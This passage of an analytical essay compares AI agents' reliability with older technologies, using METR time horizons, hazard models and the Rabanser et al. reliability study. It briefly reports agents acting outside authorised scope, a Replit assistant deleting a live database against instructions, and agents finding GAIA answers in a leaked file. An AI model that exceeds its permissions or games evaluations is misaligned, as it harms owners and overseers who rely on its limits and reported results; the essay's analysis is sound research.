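When Ord wrote, the best AI model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. He considered that close enough to the 3.1 predicted by a constant hazard rate, given the noise in the data. But METR's original paper reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and every ratio in the table is above 3.1. Agents therefore fail short tasks more often than a constant hazard rate would predict from their results on long ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on.

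Zhao shows that we cannot settle this from METR's curve. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant hazard. As tasks get longer, the agent soon starts failing the hard ones, so most of its successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. The average success rate therefore falls quickly at first and then more slowly, even though the hazard never changes within a task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

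Repeated runs are a better test. If every task has a constant hazard, succeeding four times at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a four-hour task of the same kind. The horizon for four successes out of four should then be four times shorter than the ordinary one. According to figures by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.4 times shorter. So repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome more often than the half-life model predicts. Either the hazard rises during a task, or human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent.

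*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising hazard, but its projections are hard to reconcile with its measurements. It reports an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but the compounding rule gives 2%.

The disagreement matters most at high success rates. If Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, the half-life model gives it a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. A curve of METR's type through Mythos Preview's two measured horizons gives about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. These data therefore don't show how long a task an owner could safely leave to an agent unchecked.

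### A job with twenty steps

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete 82% of 20-step jobs correctly if errors are independent. At 99.9% per step, it will complete 98%. A check after every step can produce the same improvement without a better agent. The table assumes a check that catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one.

| Per 1,000 jobs | Correct | Silently wrong | Passed to a person |
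|---|---|---|---|
| 99% per step, no check | 818 | 182 | 0 |
| 99.9% per step, no check | 980 | 20 | 0 |
| 99%, and a person takes over after a caught error | 818 | 17 | 165 |
| 99%, and the agent retries after a caught error | 980 | 20 | 0 |

Retrying looks far better than calling a person, but the last row is calculated as if a new attempt were as likely to succeed as any other step. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

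Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, which makes its overall success rate 50%. Allowing three attempts at each task, with a perfect check of the results, would raise that rate to 63%. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the same approach would raise it to 88%. When failures cluster on certain tasks, as they did on NYNEX's difficult callers, retrying helps less and passing work to a person helps more.

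The quality of the check matters just as much. If the check caught only half of the wrong steps, the agent that retries would complete 90% of jobs correctly instead of 98%.

### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how agents fail as well as how often. They borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

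- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general tasks that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest.

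Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeded in a share p of the runs, its consistency on that task was (2p − 1)². Five successes and five failures both score 1, because the owner knows what to expect in either case. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules and gave more realistic confidence estimates. They also handled real technical faults well, but some still failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

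Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, has the newest results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and the reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent is among the worst at recognising its own failures. It was more confident about a task it got right than one it got wrong only 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing and 75% for the best agent.

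How far reliability lags depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Between the lowest and highest scores on the tracker, the failure rate falls about fourfold, from 83% to 20%, while the distance from a perfect reliability score falls 2.4-fold, from 0.31 to 0.13. By this measure, reliability still improves, but more slowly than the failure rate.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *New Paper* that an agent that never fails would be reliable, but current agents are far from that. If two agents are equally accurate, one that always fails the same tasks is much easier to use than one that fails different tasks every day. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering.

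The evidence has other weaknesses. Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and the researchers tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. A language model judged the safety violations. Agents could also find GAIA's answers in three ways, including in a file left within their reach, until the team closed these gaps.

In METR's data, the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. This does not contradict the study by Rabanser and colleagues, because the 80% horizon rises whenever an agent fails less often, while the study's measures were designed so that accuracy alone would not raise them. METR's data are encouraging for an owner who wants fewer failures, but an owner who needs to know which results to check has gained much less.

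### How agents compare on the five explanations

Agents' inputs are about as open as those of free translation services. People can ask for anything, and the web pages, files and messages an agent reads can change while it works. But an owner can limit what the agent can do in response.

Coding agents can easily detect many of their own failures by running the program and its tests, though tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Outside coding, an agent often has little besides its own confidence for judging whether it has succeeded, and the tracker shows that this confidence can be unreliable.

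Agents' errors range from a clumsy email summary to a deleted customer database. *It's time to be right*, an essay by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that the rate of defects will limit the use of agents more than their capabilities will. Some errors are merely annoying. The engineer recalls an agent that needed five attempts to draw a statistical curve and insisted each time that he was wrong. When defects are rare but serious, mainly experts can use the agents, because somebody has to review and debug the results, and debugging often takes far more understanding than building the software did.

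That makes help from people expensive. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, and they redo it from scratch whenever review shows that the agent failed. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Agent's success rate | Human time if review takes 15 minutes | Human time if review takes 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 46 minutes |

An agent that fails one job in five already saves more than half the work if its output is quick to review, but if review is slow, even an agent with one-twentieth as many failures saves less than a quarter. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking.

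### Narrow systems, mail sorting and robot cells

A company can make an agent resemble AT&T's collect-call system by limiting its actions. A customer can describe a problem in any words, but the agent can only look up a booking, offer a refund within the rules or call in a person. This loses much of the appeal of an agent, which is that nobody has to define the job in advance. METEO's history also suggests that the agent's coverage may hardly grow after launch.

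Given the objection, narrow systems are a poor basis for forecasting agents in general, but they are still a good guide to which agents will work unsupervised first. The company can permit one more action at a time and check the results. Falling back on a person will take more work than it did at AT&T, though, because whoever takes over a half-finished job has to find out what the agent has already done.

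Mail sorting is the most hopeful comparison, since people's share of the work kept shrinking for decades. Much of that decline depended on a list of valid addresses and on keyers who needed only four seconds per image. An agent that writes a market analysis has no such list, and checking the analysis may take an hour.

Some of agents' work is closer to reading an address, because other software can catch some of the mistakes. A booking system rejects a flight that doesn't exist, and a compiler rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules. In work like this, the share done by people could shrink steadily, as it did in the postal service. Companies would have to count how often people take over to know whether this was happening.

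The history of robots in car plants suggests rebuilding the workplace around the machine. The Amazon Web Services engineer describes software that works rather like a fixture, such as programming tools that rule out whole classes of defects and strict policies on what an agent's tools may do. But if a job is regular enough to specify fully in advance, ordinary software can usually do it without an agent. Agents are more useful for the irregular steps within a job, such as reading a supplier's complaint before a conventional program issues the credit note.

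A fence is also enough to contain a welding robot that repeats the same movements, but in several cases in 2026, agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. Limits on an agent's access are still worth having, but owners have to test whether the agent can get around them. They must also check the agent's work within those limits, because restricting access doesn't make the work correct.

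### Speech, translation and picking robots

Conversational speech recognition had two problems that software agents may also face. Progress on the Switchboard benchmark stalled for about seven years, and in 2022 commercial services were still about seven years behind the research record. METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks, which suggests a similar gap between test results and real work.

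However, a speech recogniser only produces a transcript, so if it mishears one word, it will usually still get most of the following words right. An agent acts on what it reads, and if it misunderstands a file at the start, it may base hours of work on the mistake. The history of speech recognition therefore overstates how reliable agents will be on long tasks, even if they improve faster than speech recognition did.

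Open translation has more in common with agents. Both accept almost any request and produce fluent output that can hide serious errors. The same system may be used for trivial jobs and dangerous ones. Machine translation spread quickly where readers could tolerate mistakes, while professionals kept revising the translations that mattered. Rabanser and colleagues describe the same pattern in coding assistants, which became widely used despite imperfect reliability because people review their output.

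The best argument against this comparison is that code, unlike a translation, can be run to see whether it works. Good tests could let a company accept code that nobody has read line by line, which would remove the minimum reading time that translation editors still need. That could make software development much easier to automate than translation. But this advantage is limited to what the tests check. A program can pass all of them and still be insecure or hard to maintain, and other work an agent might do, such as writing a business plan or a letter to a client, has no tests to pass.

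Picking robots also resemble agents in that their failures change their surroundings. A dropped bottle gets in the way of the next robot. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In both cases, somebody has to repair the damage as well as finish the original job.

Software agents have some large advantages over robots. An agent can practise on a copy of a database, and its owner can restore an earlier version of a file. Developers can send an improvement to every agent at once, without building new hardware. But when an agent sends an email or pays a bill, nobody can reliably undo it. As with picking robots, one person can supervise many agents only if problems are rare or quick to fix.

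### Whether agents are too different for any comparison

A sceptic could reject all of these histories because agents improve so much faster. In the half-life model, the failure rate on a short task halves whenever the time horizon doubles, which would be every 4.3 to 7 months. On Switchboard, halving the error rate took 4.2 years in good periods. A tenfold cut in errors would take agents 14 to 23 months, while speech recognition needed 14 years. With METR's type of curve for Mythos Preview, it would still take only 17 to 28 months.

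The sceptic's argument fits well with a view that usually supports slower forecasts. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress is a "march of nines". Like Vance, he expects each nine to take the same amount of work, and he thinks production software resembles driving because mistakes can be so costly. Patel objected that much of the time in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which current models already provide. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, a field with more money and better tools may get through them faster.

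The pace at which software agents are improving is the best reason to doubt that they will take as long to become reliable as older technologies did. It is weaker evidence about how much work will be left to people. The trend comes from well-defined tasks, covers only a few years at its faster rate, and is little help in predicting success rates of 99% or more. Older technologies also improved quickly for a time and then slowed. Even if the trend continues, someone may still have to read every result.

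Software agents can check and retry their own work, as some earlier systems could. AT&T's recogniser could try its next-best guess when a card number was invalid, and postal machines did the same with addresses. Unlike those systems, an agent can write a check for a job that nobody has done before. If it has misunderstood the job, it may build the same misunderstanding into the check. A test written by someone else is safer, but writing it takes some of the human time that the agent was supposed to save.

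### Coding, customer service and office work

The best comparison depends on the task. Results from Rabanser and colleagues suggest this, since agents' reliability improved more on τ-bench, which tests structured customer service, than on GAIA, which tests open-ended work. Agents also became better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. The researchers caution that differences in difficulty and method may explain part of the gap. Neither benchmark measures how much work people still do, so the comparisons below rest more on the features of each task than on records of use.

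Customer service is closest to the narrow telephone systems. A company can list the permitted actions, check each one against its records and keep people available to handle the rest. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, which a conventional program can often catch by recalculating the amount. A company that limits its agent this way could quickly automate a large share of calls, but that share might then stop growing, as METEO's did.

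Code with thorough tests falls between translation and mail sorting. The tests can reject a lot of bad work before anyone sees it, so the human share of the work could keep shrinking as the agents and the tests improve. Small internal tools may soon need no review, since their users can tolerate a fault. For software that handles payments or medical records, the history of translation is the better guide until reviewers can rely on something other than reading the code.

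Open-ended office work most resembles translation. A report on a possible acquisition can be well written and mostly right but wrong about the one figure the decision depends on. The person who asked for it often cannot find the error without repeating part of the research. Agents will probably do most of the drafting in such work well before anyone can safely stop checking the results.

Overall, open translation is the best single guide to software agents, although agents will probably become reliable faster than it did. Mail sorting is the better guide wherever an independent check can catch most errors and a person can deal with the rest in seconds. A job can also move from one group to the other. If a company finds an easy way to check its agents' reports, such as a program that traces every figure back to its source, the reviewer no longer has to read everything with equal care.
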